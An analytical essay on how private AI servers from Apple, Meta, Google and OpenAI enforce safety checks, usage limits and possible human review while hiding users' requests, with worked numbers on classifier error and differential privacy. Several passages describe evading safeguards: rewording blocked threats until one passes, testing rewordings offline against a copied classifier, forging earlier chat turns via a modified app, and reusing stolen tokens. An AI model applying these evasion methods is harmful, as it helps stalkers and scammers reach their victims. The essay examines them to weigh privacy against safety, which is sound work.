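The Identity Service could still refuse a token to someone Apple had banned on other evidence, such as a police report. PCC's guarantees would allow this because the ban doesn't depend on reading any PCC request. Apple uses a similar check in Private Access Tokens, a related system that helps websites recognise genuine devices. In a 2022 talk, Apple explained that the service behind those tokens verifies that a user's account is in good standing.

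### Could Apple pass on a fraud score?

The Identity Service sees the account and the device, so it may have signs of fraud that the rest of PCC lacks, such as a new account that requests tokens on many machines. It could turn those signs into a short score and send it with the TGT. Later services could then give risky users smaller allowances without learning who they are.

How much privacy users would lose depends on the length of the score and how Apple assigned it. An 8-bit score has 256 possible values. If PCC had 256 million users and Apple divided them evenly among those values, a million people would share each score. But if Apple reserved one value for 20 suspects, any request with that value would come from one of the 20. An audit would therefore have to check how many people share each score as well as its length.

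Whether Apple passes any fraud data in this way remains unconfirmed. Zhou and colleagues found near-identical TGTs on different devices, which suggests that Apple doesn't write a readable score into them. Apple could still convey a score indirectly by signing risky users' tokens with a different key.

### Does the node check the token at all?

Any sanction enforced by the node depends on the node rejecting bad tokens. The two studies from 2026 describe this check differently.

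Dittmar and colleagues tested the live service and found that requests failed when the TGT was completely invalid but succeeded when only certain parts of it, including the signature, were wrong. They concluded that the node checks some parts of the token and ignores others. Zhou and colleagues examined Apple's published code and found that the node checks the signature of every TGT, but that a setting, off by default, determines whether a failed check stops the request. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* summarises the finding more broadly, saying that PCC doesn't reject requests because of invalid TGTs.

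Both accounts could be right. A node might fail to recognise a completely invalid token before reaching the setting that Zhou and colleagues found. The published code could also differ from the software on the live servers. Either way, both studies found that an invalid signature doesn't stop a request. Apple would have to enforce the full check before it could rely on nodes to exclude anyone.

Tokens can also be stolen. Zhou and colleagues showed that TGTs taken from one Mac worked on another, and that the thief's requests counted against the victim's allowance. The relay hides the thief's address, so Apple couldn't trace the requests to the thief. If Apple had blocked tokens for harmful content, the victim would have been blocked and might have seen only a message that Apple Intelligence was unavailable.

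Apple moved the tokens to better-protected storage in macOS 26.2. According to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*, this made theft harder but did not rule it out, and Apple was working on further fixes. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying each token cryptographically to its rightful user. The challenge would be to do that without giving Apple a new way to recognise the device.

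### Fifty requests in a week

Suppose a man uses a language model to find and frighten a former partner who has moved away. He sends 50 requests in a week. Ten are openly threatening, and the other 40 look harmless on their own, such as asking for a summary of her public posts or a friendly note asking her cousin for news. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the open threats and 5% of the other requests (all these numbers are invented).

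On average, the filter blocks eight of the threats and two of the harmless-looking requests. An ordinary service and PCC would both stop those ten if they used the same filter, but they differ in what happens afterwards.

On an ordinary service that keeps records, the filter is practically certain to flag at least one request during the week. A reviewer opens the conversation and finds the summaries and the note to the cousin, which now look like preparation. The provider can ban the man, search for his other accounts and notify the police if the danger seems imminent and credible. If it bans him at the end of the second day, after about 14 requests, he can't send the other 36.

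On PCC, he gets answers to 40 of the 50. Nobody sees the requests together, and no record of a refusal remains after the node deletes the data. He can also reword a blocked threat and try again. If each new wording has a 20% chance of getting through, independently of the others, he has a 67% chance of succeeding within five attempts. A check that covered the whole conversation would make this harder, but he could start a new conversation each time.

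The limits on volume don't help either, because fifty requests a week is about seven a day, less than 1% of the daily limit that Dittmar and colleagues measured.

Even a node that stored every TGT, against the rules, would reveal little. Suppose PCC has 1,000 nodes and routes each request to one at random. There is a 71% chance that some node would handle at least two of the man's 50 requests, but only about a 2% chance that any node would handle three or more. Detecting the pattern would require pooling the nodes' records, which would create the history that statelessness forbids.

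Suppose Apple let nodes report a TGT whenever the filter blocked a request, and the man kept the same TGT all week. Ten reports about one token would stand out from occasional false alarms. Apple could block the token and cut him off, at least until he obtained another. But it wouldn't know his name, his intentions or the woman's identity, so it would have nothing useful to tell the police and no way to warn her.

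### The six functions on PCC

The table separates sanctions for heavy use from sanctions for harmful content, because Apple's guarantees treat them so differently.

| Function | Status on PCC | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | In use, to an unknown extent | Dittmar and colleagues report filters similar to those of other models but didn't measure how many harmful requests they stop |
| Reading | Forbidden | Apple bars its staff from users' data, and nodes have no tools for opening requests |
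| Linking | Forbidden between conversations; possible within one, with no public evidence of use against misuse | PCC must delete data after responding, but its conversation system keeps limited information between requests |
| Sanctioning for heavy use | In use | Researchers measured a limit of about 1,000 requests a day per TGT and suspensions of one to two months |
| Sanctioning for harmful content | Possible but unused against a token; forbidden against the account behind it | The TGT travels inside the request for future action against abuse, but blind signatures hide whose it is |
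| Learning in aggregate | Possible, with no public evidence of use against misuse | Approved metrics can leave a node |
| Patching | In use | Apple controls the software and has already fixed a flaw that an outside researcher found |

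## Can safety checks run inside a private server, and who learns the result?

Private Cloud Compute can refuse a request without reporting it to Apple, but Apple has published little about how its filters work. Meta has published more about the private servers behind *Private Processing*, which lets people use AI on their WhatsApp messages. End-to-end encryption otherwise prevents Meta from reading those messages. Models on the servers can check whether a text breaks Meta's rules, and Meta has tried to prevent its staff from learning the results.

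Meta promises in its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) that messages shared with the system do not become available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else. Like Apple's design, the system relies on anonymous tokens, a relay and attestation. Fastly runs the relay, and Cloudflare keeps the transparency log. Meta uses AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics processors instead of its own chips.

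### From the phone to the output guard

Suppose a woman comes home to 200 unread messages in her building's group chat and asks WhatsApp for a summary. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, an audit by the security firm NCC Group, describe how the system handled such a request in the first half of 2025:

1. The phone encrypts the messages for a node that runs the *orchestrator*, a program that coordinates the models.
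2. The orchestrator decrypts the messages. It checks the attestation of a second protected machine and sends them there over an encrypted connection.
3. A language model on the second machine writes the summary and returns it.
4. The orchestrator sends the summary to a third protected machine, where another model, the *output guard*, checks whether it complies with Meta's standards.
5. The orchestrator returns the result to the phone.

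The summariser was Llama 3 8B, a model that anyone can download. The output guard was an internal Meta model whose instructions Meta also kept private. The auditors don't list the standards the guard applied or describe what happened to a summary that failed. The orchestrator presumably withheld it, since the guard checked "potential responses".

Meta's white paper doesn't name the output guard. It says more generally that several models can work together on a request and that some may classify their inputs. A guard's input can be another model's output, so the two accounts are compatible, but Meta may have changed the models since the audit.

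The guard's verdict can mislead the provider about the user. Suppose a neighbour threatens the woman in the group chat, and she asks for a summary of it. An accurate summary will mention the threat, and the guard might flag it even though she is the target. A provider that sanctioned people for flagged summaries would often punish the wrong person.

The guard can also make mistakes. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the models and their instructions fit for purpose, but they warn that untrusted text can manipulate any language model, so they treat guardrails as an extra layer of defence rather than a firm security boundary. Because they were assessing security and privacy, they didn't measure how many harmful summaries the guard caught.

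Adding a guard also adds a privacy risk, because one more machine handles the text in readable form. The auditors considered what would happen if someone inside Meta replaced the guard with a version that recorded conversations. The main defence is that the orchestrator checks the guard's attestation before sending it anything.

### Why Meta hides the size of a verdict

Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not how long it is. If the guard answered "safe" for an acceptable summary and "unsafe: threat of violence" for a bad one, the second reply would be 22 characters longer. Someone at Meta who watched the encrypted traffic between the machines could infer the verdict from the reply's length.

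A classifier's output can be sensitive on its own. If a classifier looks for signs of suicide, an observer who sees a positive result learns something intimate about the conversation. Meta therefore promises that neither it nor WhatsApp can observe information that would let them infer a classifier's output, such as the size of the traffic between the orchestrator and the classifiers.

The usual remedy is *padding*, adding meaningless data until all messages have the same length. The NCC Group auditors found no padding in the summary service in 2025. They rated the issue informational, their lowest level, and Meta accepted the risk. The white paper says Meta can't observe these sizes but doesn't explain how the system hides them.

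The length of the final answer could also reveal the verdict. In an invented example, a system handles a million requests and refuses 1,000 of them, always with the same short sentence. If one in 2,000 ordinary answers has the same length as that sentence, about 500 of them will look identical to a refusal from outside. An observer who guesses "refused" whenever that length appears will be right in 1,000 of about 1,500 cases, or two-thirds of the time. If padding gives 30% of ordinary answers the same length as a refusal, the same guess will be right only about once in 300 cases.

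A verdict that leaks through the length of an answer matters more if the observer can tell who sent the request. The relay hides the phone's network address while the system chooses a node. Afterward, depending on the feature, the phone may send encrypted requests to the node directly through Meta's infrastructure, and Meta may then see the address. Meta still couldn't read the text, but the address would be a strong clue about whose conversation led to the verdict.

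### Are Meta's "integrity" rules safety checks?

The white paper lists the kinds of files whose fingerprints Meta records in Cloudflare's log. Two of them, "thresholds for integrity checks" and an "integrity database", belong to the orchestrator and have names that suggest content moderation. The reports that users can export from WhatsApp also include fingerprints of "integrity models".

Meta doesn't define "integrity" in these entries. Elsewhere in the document, the word has its usual security meaning, that nobody has altered the data or code. But technology companies, including Meta, also use it for their work against harmful content and fake accounts.

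The content-safety reading is more likely. A classifier produces a score, so someone has to set a threshold above which the system acts. A check for altered software needs no threshold because it compares two fingerprints, which either match or don't. The phrase "integrity models" also supports the content-safety reading, but Meta hasn't confirmed it or said what the database contains. It could hold fingerprints of known illegal images, a list of banned phrases or something else.

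Meta has good reason to log such files, whatever their purpose. Trail of Bits warns in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that any input a trusted execution environment fails to measure can become a vulnerability. Changing a classifier's threshold can change which conversations it flags. If Meta could replace the file containing the threshold without a log entry, it could alter the checks while the server's program code still passed attestation.

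### What published thresholds reveal

As with Apple's log, an entry contains only a file's fingerprint, so outsiders can tell that Meta has changed the thresholds but not whether it made the checks stricter or looser.

Meta would have to release the file for that. Meta divides logged files into "auditable" ones, which eligible researchers can inspect, and private ones. Programs are auditable, while models and their instructions are private. The white paper doesn't assign the thresholds or the database to either group.

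Someone might recover a very simple file from its fingerprint. If the file held a single threshold between 0.00 and 1.00, anyone who knew its format could compute the fingerprints for all 101 possible values and look for the match. Ten such thresholds would have about 10²⁰ combinations. Meta could prevent this guessing by adding a long random number to the file.

Auditors could use the thresholds to hold Meta to account. If the threshold for one category fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the system would start to refuse requests it used to answer, and people could ask why. But a threshold means little without the classifier that produces the scores, because 0.6 could be strict with one classifier and lenient with another. Meta could also change what the system refuses by replacing the classifier, without changing the thresholds.

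People who want to avoid the checks face the same limitation. Knowing that the threshold is 0.8 barely helps a scammer who can't find out that his letter scores 0.83. If he also had the model, he could score thousands of versions on his own computer and send only one that passed. If 1% of rewordings passed, he would find about ten by trying 1,000, and Meta would have received no suspicious requests.

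An attacker who doesn't have a copy of the safety-check model has to test rewordings on the live service. He learns only whether each version passes, and each phone's credentials work a limited number of times. Keeping the model secret therefore slows evasion, though a patient attacker can still learn a lot from refusals.

Meta's choice to keep the models private thus protects the checks from misusers but reduces public scrutiny. Auditors can partly make up for this. At the time of the NCC Group review, Meta planned to show the private files to third parties who signed a confidentiality agreement. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing copies with an outside organisation, so that someone could prove which model had been running if a dispute arose. An auditor with access could also publish the classifier's error rates without publishing the classifier.

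### What can still leave the server

Meta's engineers need some information from the servers to keep them working. The white paper describes several ways information can leave the servers, and each could in principle carry something about the result of a safety check.

A line of a text log can leave the server only if it matches a pattern that engineers have approved in advance, and the filter that checks this is part of the attested software. The approved patterns must not contain user data, but a line that said only "request blocked" would still reveal a safety check's verdict, so the engineers also have to consider what a line implies.

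Structured logs have fixed fields, such as a request identifier, the operation and the type of error. If the software recorded a refusal as an error, the log would link that verdict to a particular request. Meta doesn't say how the system records refusals, but logging them this way would break its promise to hide verdicts.

Programs keep numeric counters, such as the total number of requests or errors, and software outside the protected machine collects them regularly. Meta considers these counters safe to export without further filtering because they contain only numbers, although engineers review each counter.

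Meta can see how busy a machine's processors are and how much power its graphics processors draw. Very frequent readings might show that an extra model had run on a request. Meta limits how often it takes some of these readings and doesn't break down processor use by program.

Web search is the only one of these exits designed to carry text based on what a user wrote. If someone asks the AI for last night's football score, a model inside the server writes a search query and sends it in plain text to Meta's ordinary infrastructure, which passes it to a search company. Each prompt can produce at most five queries of up to 100 characters each, so up to 500 characters can leave the server. Meta doesn't associate the queries with the user's identity. The user can see each query and can turn web search off.

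The search exit lets Meta read search queries, but not the rest of the conversation. If a stalker asks the AI where his former partner works now, the query may well contain her name and town. Meta could refuse to run certain searches or count how often people make them. But it wouldn't know who had asked, and a careful stalker would switch web search off. The white paper presents the limits as privacy measures and doesn't mention checking queries for misuse.

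The audits found weaknesses in some of these exits. NCC Group reported two problems with log filtering and a more serious one that let the software controlling the host machine attach a network connection to the protected machine and take data out through it. Meta fixed all three. A separate review, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. In one of the less severe issues, the phone app could log sensitive data related to the AI's work. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model.

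### Could Meta count the requests it blocks?

Meta promises that it can't infer a classifier's output, and a simple count of blocked requests could break that promise. Meta's rules otherwise seem to allow the count, because it is a number and contains no user data.

Software outside a node might read its counter of blocked requests every minute and see 41 at 10:01 and 42 at 10:02. If the node handled 500 requests in that minute, each had a 1 in 500 chance of being the blocked one. If it handled only one, Meta would know that the request was blocked. If the phone had connected directly, Meta might also have its network address.

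A count that combined all nodes over a whole day would reveal far less about any one request. The system could protect people further with *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise to statistics so that one person's data hardly affects the result:

published count = true count + random noise

A common choice is noise from a Laplace distribution, which is usually close to zero and occasionally large. Its average size is *s*/*ε*, where *s* is the most that one person can change the count and *ε* sets the strength of the protection. Smaller values of *ε* protect people better.

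If the aim is to protect a single request, *s* is 1. With *ε* = 0.1, the average size of the noise is 10. If the system blocked 10,000 requests that day, the published count would be off by about 0.1%, so Meta would easily notice if the number doubled. Yet the odds that a particular request was blocked would change by a factor of at most *e*^0.1, or about 11%.

The noise has to be larger to protect everything one person does in a day. If the system counted at most 50 blocked requests per person, *s* would be 50 and the noise would average 500, or 5% of the total. Meta could still detect a doubling of the total, but it might miss a small new scam.

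The system would have to add the noise before the count left the protected machines, or Meta could read the original number. Meta's counters currently leave without further filtering, so a private count would need a different route. It is also unclear, for Meta as for Apple, whether counting goes beyond fulfilling the user's request. Meta writes that the orchestrator uses the contents of a request only to fulfill it. A noisy daily total seems compatible with the spirit of Meta's promises, though a strict reader could disagree. Meta hasn't said whether it keeps such a total.

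### Private chats with Meta AI

By October 2026, the white paper covered AI chat through Private Processing as well as summaries and writing suggestions. Open-ended chat offers many more opportunities for misuse than those narrow tasks, and it poses a harder problem for Meta because nobody at the company can review a conversation that goes badly wrong.

Meta can't read ordinary WhatsApp messages either, and many people value this, but two differences weaken that comparison as a defense of private AI chats. Meta only delivers the messages two people exchange, whereas its model writes half of an AI chat. Also, either person in an ordinary conversation can show it to someone else if it turns threatening, but an AI chat has only one person present, so no one else can raise the alarm if that person is planning to hurt somebody.

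An automated check on Meta's servers could cover a whole conversation, as on PCC. The servers keep nothing between requests, so the phone sends the conversation so far with each new message.

However, the user controls the phone that supplies this history. Someone with a modified app might rewrite earlier messages, or insert fake answers in which the model agreed to help, to make another harmful answer seem consistent. The credentials are meant to admit only genuine WhatsApp apps, but Bakos Lang and colleagues note that no explicit mechanism verifies that the app is unaltered while it runs. Leaving out earlier messages is less useful to someone misusing the model, because the model doesn't see them either.

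The importance of human review depends partly on who is in danger. If a teenager writes about killing himself, a check inside the server can change the answer, for example by adding a crisis line number, without anyone else learning what he wrote. But nobody can follow up if he ignores the advice. If a man describes his plan to attack a colleague, the system can refuse to help and urge him to stop, but it can't warn the colleague.

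Meta's list of threats covers malicious insiders, compromised suppliers and users who attack other users' data. It doesn't include a person who uses the AI to harm someone outside the conversation. The omission is understandable in a white paper about protecting messages, but as a result the paper explains the privacy of a safety check much better than its effectiveness.

### What Google says about Private AI Compute

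Google has built a similar system for features that need more computing power than a phone can provide. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the system runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. It says that the data is available only to the user and not to Google, whose staff don't have even the emergency access that companies usually keep.

The document does not describe any content-safety checks. It mentions Google's investments in responsible AI and describes monitoring for cyberattacks on the system, but it does not indicate whether a classifier examines requests or answers. Google may well use such checks without describing them, or rely on the Gemini models' trained refusals.

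Google is clearer about limits on use. A separate server authenticates the device, limits its use of the service and gives it an anonymous token, so the request never includes the user's identity. Like Apple, Google can restrict heavy use this way without reading anything, but Google's document doesn't mention withholding tokens from people who make harmful requests.

By default, Google's rules bar any data from leaving the protected system through logs, monitoring or crash records, and each exception depends on how sensitive the data is. Where a feature needs statistics, protected software combines the data of many users so that Google receives only anonymous results, such as counts protected by differential privacy. Google could use this software to count blocked requests privately, but it doesn't say whether it does.

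| | Meta's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks | An output guard in 2025; "integrity" models and thresholds in 2026, probably for content safety | Not described |
| Who learns a verdict | Possibly the user, through a refusal; by design, nobody at Meta | Not described |
| Limits on heavy use | Anonymous credentials that work a limited number of times | A separate server limits use and issues anonymous tokens |
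| Logs | Only approved patterns and fields | No export by default |
| Statistics | Numeric counters, exported without further filtering | Anonymous totals, for example with differential privacy |
| What outsiders can inspect | Programs, for eligible researchers; models and instructions are private | Fingerprints of programs in a public ledger; auditors can examine programs and source code |

Outsiders would find it harder to discover an unannounced safety check in Google's system than in Apple's. Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs before they handle users' requests, but in November 2025 it was still only planning to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers. It relied on NCC Group to review the design, and says the firm validated it against strict privacy and security guidelines. Such a validation can support the claim that Google doesn't read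 requests, but the public can't learn from it which requests the system refuses.

### Preventing an answer and knowing about a request

A safety check inside a private server can block a harmful answer even if its result stays secret. That is enough when the person needs the answer to cause harm. If someone wants to make a nerve agent but doesn't know how, a refusal keeps the instructions from him whether or not anyone else learns of it.

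A refusal achieves much less when the person could do the harm without the AI. Suppose 100 people each ask an AI to help them frighten a former partner, and the check stops every request. If 80 of them could write the threats themselves, the check has prevented at most 20 from going ahead. The server deleted the other 80 requests, which were valuable mainly as warnings.

Secrecy also gives the misuser an advantage, because he learns that his wording failed while the provider doesn't learn that he tried.

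A provider can learn about a request only if some information about it leaves the server. The smallest useful report would be a single bit indicating that the system had flagged a particular request, but Meta has promised to hide its classifiers' verdicts, which rules out even that report.

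## Could a private server report serious misuse to human reviewers?

OpenAI has proposed weaker privacy for ChatGPT than Meta promises for its private servers. Conversations would be private even from OpenAI's staff unless automated systems found something serious enough to show to a person. Such an exception would restore some of the ability to read conversations and sanction users that a private server removes. It would also send reviewers a great many innocent conversations unless the software that selects them almost never made mistakes.

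### What OpenAI has promised and what it has built

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encrypting ChatGPT but had no timeline. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that encryption would probably start with temporary chats, which don't appear in a user's history.

A month later, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that OpenAI was developing features to keep data private even from its employees. As an exception, automated systems would still look for serious misuse. The most critical risks, which he listed as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and society-wide harm, might go to human review.

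OpenAI repeated the plan in November 2025, during a lawsuit in which the New York Times sought access to users' conversations. According to the statement quoted in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's long-term roadmap included client-side encryption, which would help make private conversations "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". Only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

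With client-side encryption, the user's device encrypts data using a key that the provider doesn't have. That works for storing old conversations, but a model can't answer a message it can't read, so OpenAI would also need something like a private server to process new ones. Privacy Guides found it unclear what OpenAI planned. Taken literally, the statement also contradicts itself, because a reviewer can't open a conversation that is inaccessible to everyone at OpenAI. Human review would require some part of the system to be able to release the text.

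OpenAI's releases since then have been mainly for businesses. Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's related requests, began rolling out to a small group of companies in September 2026, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). On 25 November, Altman announced a test of a companion product, Private Inference. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, describes it as running models in isolated, attested hardware that OpenAI's own engineers are not supposed to be able to see inside. If it works that way, OpenAI will have its own private server.

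Neither product includes the human reviewers in the 2025 plan. OpenAI still has people review images that may show child sexual abuse, but it is unclear whether they will also review such images sent to Private Inference.

Ordinary ChatGPT users have received much less privacy protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer plans. In October 2026 OpenAI introduced "locked chats", which hide selected conversations behind a PIN. The PIN protects against someone who picks up the user's phone, but Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* notes that the chats are not end-to-end encrypted and that locking them doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps them.

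Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that such infrastructure can support strong safeguards "without making routine human access the default". That wording does not rule out human access in unusual cases. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

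### From a flag to a reviewer's screen

OpenAI hasn't published a design for its exception, but the techniques that private servers already use suggest one. Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has bought a gun and asks what time his ex-wife's office closes.

1. A classifier on the node assigns the conversation to the category "threat to life" and gives it a score of 0.97.
2. A rule in the node's attested software compares this result with published criteria, which might require a score of at least 0.95 and the agreement of a second model.
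3. The conversation meets the criteria, so the node encrypts an excerpt to a key that only the review team holds, and sends it out.
4. A reviewer reads the excerpt and either dismisses it or alerts the police.
5. The system adds one to a public count of disclosures.

The provider could divide the review team's key between two organisations, so that one curious employee couldn't open anything alone.

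In a service that stores encrypted conversations, the node could release the key to the conversation instead of an excerpt. The reviewer could then read all of it, including parts unrelated to the threat. An excerpt exposes less but can mislead, for example by showing three lines about a gun without the twenty pages of screenplay before them. Releasing a key would suit ChatGPT, which saves conversation history. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) does not save it, so a node there could release only what it holds in memory at that moment.

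The reviewer also needs to know who wrote the message. Most ChatGPT users sign in, so OpenAI could keep the account name outside the protected hardware and match it to the excerpt. PCC uses a relay and anonymous tokens to hide the sender's identity, so a reviewer might read a credible threat and have no name to give the police.

Apple could have each device include the user's account name with a request, encrypted so that it could be read only if the request were disclosed to reviewers. Apple's Identity Service would have to sign the encrypted name, or a user could substitute someone else's. But Apple would then have a way to link a Private Cloud Compute request to a person, and it could no longer promise that requests are available only to the user.

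### Fewer than one flag in 100 would be right

Because serious misuse is rare, even a good classifier is an unreliable guide to which conversations people should read. For illustration, a service might handle 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Its classifier might catch 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest.

| | Seriously harmful | Harmless | Total |
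|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 99,999 | 100,949 |

The classifier flags about 101,000 requests, of which only 950 (0.94%) are harmful. Reviewers would open more than 100 innocent people's conversations for each one that warranted review.

In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Then:

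share of flags that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Half the flags are correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so that *f* = *pd*/(1 − *p*). With these numbers, *f* would have to be about 0.0000095, or 1 false alarm per 105,000 harmless requests. The classifier would need to make about a hundredth as many false alarms as before while still catching 95% of harmful requests.

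The false-alarm rate also determines how many reviewers the provider needs. The last column assumes that each flag takes five minutes to review and that reviewers work eight hours a day.

| False-alarm rate | Flags per day | Share that are correct | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,949 | 0.9% | about 1,050 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,950 | 8.7% | about 114 |
| 1 in 105,000 | 1,902 | 50% | about 20 |
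| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,050 | 90% | about 11 |

OpenAI's promise of a "small" team therefore also depends on how accurately it flags requests. It would be hard to call a thousand reviewers a small, highly vetted team. To manage with 20, OpenAI would need either an extremely precise classifier or a rule so strict that it missed many real threats. If the stricter rule caught only 50% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1 harmless request in 100,000, reviewers would receive 500 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms a day, and they would not see the other 500 real cases.

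A second model that rechecks every flag could help. If it kept 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, 855 real cases and about 1,000 false ones would remain, so 46% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the second model is likely to misread the same crime stories as the first. If it kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be correct.

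The result depends heavily on the type of misuse. Matching an image against fingerprints of known abuse images is easier for software than judging whether a man's threat against his ex-wife is serious. An exception limited to known images could therefore expose far fewer innocent people than one for threats, although it would miss new images, including those made with AI.

### Ways to disclose less

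A provider could wait to release anything to human reviewers until the same person has triggered several flags, and it can enforce this wait with cryptography as well as policy. *Secret sharing* splits a key into pieces, called shares, that reveal nothing about the key until someone has enough of them.

To require two shares, the designer chooses a straight line whose height at zero is the secret. If the secret is 7, the line could be *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first flag releases the point (1, 10) and the second releases (2, 13). For every possible secret, there is a line through the first point, so that point alone doesn't reveal the secret. Only one line passes through both points, and its height at zero is 7. To require 30 shares, the designer uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

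If the 100 million daily requests come from 20 million people who make five each, each person makes 150 requests in a 30-day month. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and errors spread evenly, about 1 innocent person in 2,000 would collect three or more flags in a month. That is roughly 10,000 people a month, or 330 a day. If one flag were enough to open a conversation to reviewers, about 100,000 conversations would be wrongly opened each day.

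In practice, false alarms would cluster on particular users. A crime novelist whose requests trigger the classifier 5% of the time would have a 98% chance of reaching three flags in a month. The rule would also miss a man who mentions his gun only once. It works better for risks that build up over time. OpenAI has found that signs of self-harm or violence can be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. But someone must store each user's shares under one name or token until there are enough, and PCC's design forbids keeping such a record.

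A private server could release the category of an alert without its content, as Private Safety Processing does. OpenAI can use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer, who may share the text to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has given little detail on how it will handle false positives.

The same arrangement would work badly for individuals. If OpenAI banned people based on a category alone, more than 99% of the bans in the example would be mistakes. Those who appealed would have to hand over their conversations to prove their innocence, so most of the people who lost their privacy would have done nothing wrong. The police could also do little with a report containing only the words "threat to life, high severity".

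If users made the reports, the provider could read only what they chose to send. People who misuse the model won't report themselves, but reporting helps someone whom the model has encouraged to stop eating, or a mother who finds a disturbing conversation on her son's phone. Someone with a grudge could invent a conversation, so the reviewer needs a way to know that it is genuine. The node could sign each exchange before deleting it and leave the signature on the phone. A reviewer could then check a reported conversation even though the provider hadn't stored it.

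Publishing counts of disclosures would let outsiders judge how often they happen, though it wouldn't reduce what each one reveals. The most useful numbers would be how many conversations the system released in each category and how many of those the reviewers found serious. If a provider had to publish that it opened 100,000 conversations a day and dismissed 99% of them, it would have a strong reason to improve its classifier. The attested software should count the releases, since a provider doing its own counting could leave some out. The number of serious cases can only come from the reviewers, so an outside auditor would have to check it.

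### Would the criteria stay narrow?

A system that can disclose conversations about murder can also disclose conversations about tax evasion or a banned political party if the provider changes the criteria. A government could order the provider to do so. Critics made this argument against Apple in 2021, and Apple eventually accepted it.

In August 2021, Apple proposed to check photos uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known child abuse images. The iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, compare it with a list based on material from child-safety organisations, and upload the photo with an encrypted voucher containing the result. A cryptographic technique called secret sharing would prevent Apple from opening any voucher until an account had about 30 matches. An Apple employee would then look at reduced copies of the matching photos. If they showed abuse, Apple would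 close the account and report it.

Apple aimed for less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account. Many security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected anyway, mainly because the matching software would work equally well with any other list of images, such as protest posters. Apple replied that it would refuse demands to search for other images, and that the list would contain only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The following year, Apple itself warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others.

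Private servers now have transparency logs, so a provider couldn't add a category to the logged criteria for reporting misuse without leaving a public record. A conventional provider can change its internal instructions to reviewers without telling the public.

But Apple's proposal already had some of this protection. Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of its list so that users could confirm that every device had the same one. Critics still objected, partly because outsiders couldn't tell from the fingerprint which images were on the list. Disclosure rules written in plain words would be easier to inspect. A provider could still widen them in practice by training its classifier to classify more conversations as threatening, although a sudden rise in the public count would be a warning sign.

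Logging therefore protects well against secret changes, but it doesn't stop a parliament from openly requiring new categories. Users would know about the change. If every provider had to comply, though, users could avoid it only by running a model on their own device.

OpenAI's wording for its own exception has varied. In September 2025, Altman's example of a cyber risk was "a potential massive cybersecurity incident". The November statement quoted by Privacy Guides lists "cybersecurity threats", which could include a teenager asking how to get into a classmate's account. Neither text is a binding rule, and the difference may be accidental, but anyone writing a logged rule would have to choose between the two meanings.

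### The people outside the conversation

The argument for an exception is that a private conversation can endanger people who had no say in how private it is. The woman whose ex-husband has bought a gun never agreed to the chatbot's privacy terms. If the chatbot refuses to tell him when her office closes, she still gets no warning, and he may be able to find out by calling the office.

The strength of this case depends on how often a review would prevent harm. If reviewers could prevent one serious assault for every 100 real threats they read, the 950 threats in the example would let them prevent nine or ten assaults a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, they would open about 10,500 innocent conversations for each assault they prevented; with a rate of 1 in 105,000, they would open about 100. Many people who rejected the first ratio might accept the second, so part of the dispute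 between privacy and safety is about how accurate the classifier is.

The exception would probably prevent less harm over time as people learned about it. Careful people could use a model on their own laptops, which would send no reports. People troubled by violent thoughts might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have urged them to get help. But people who make threats are often angry or drunk rather than careful, so the exception could remain useful even if everybody knew about it.

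Children are a special case because they may be unable to seek help themselves. Altman puts safety ahead of privacy for teenagers. If a user under 18 is thinking about suicide, OpenAI will try to contact the parents and, if it can't reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. An operator can't do this if its server hides everything from it.

The child's phone could do part of the reporting by alerting a parent's phone directly, without the provider learning anything. Apple has kept a related feature, announced alongside its photo-scanning plan, that warns children about nude images in their messages. The check runs on the device, so Apple doesn't see the result. But alerting a parent could endanger the child if the parent is the abuser.

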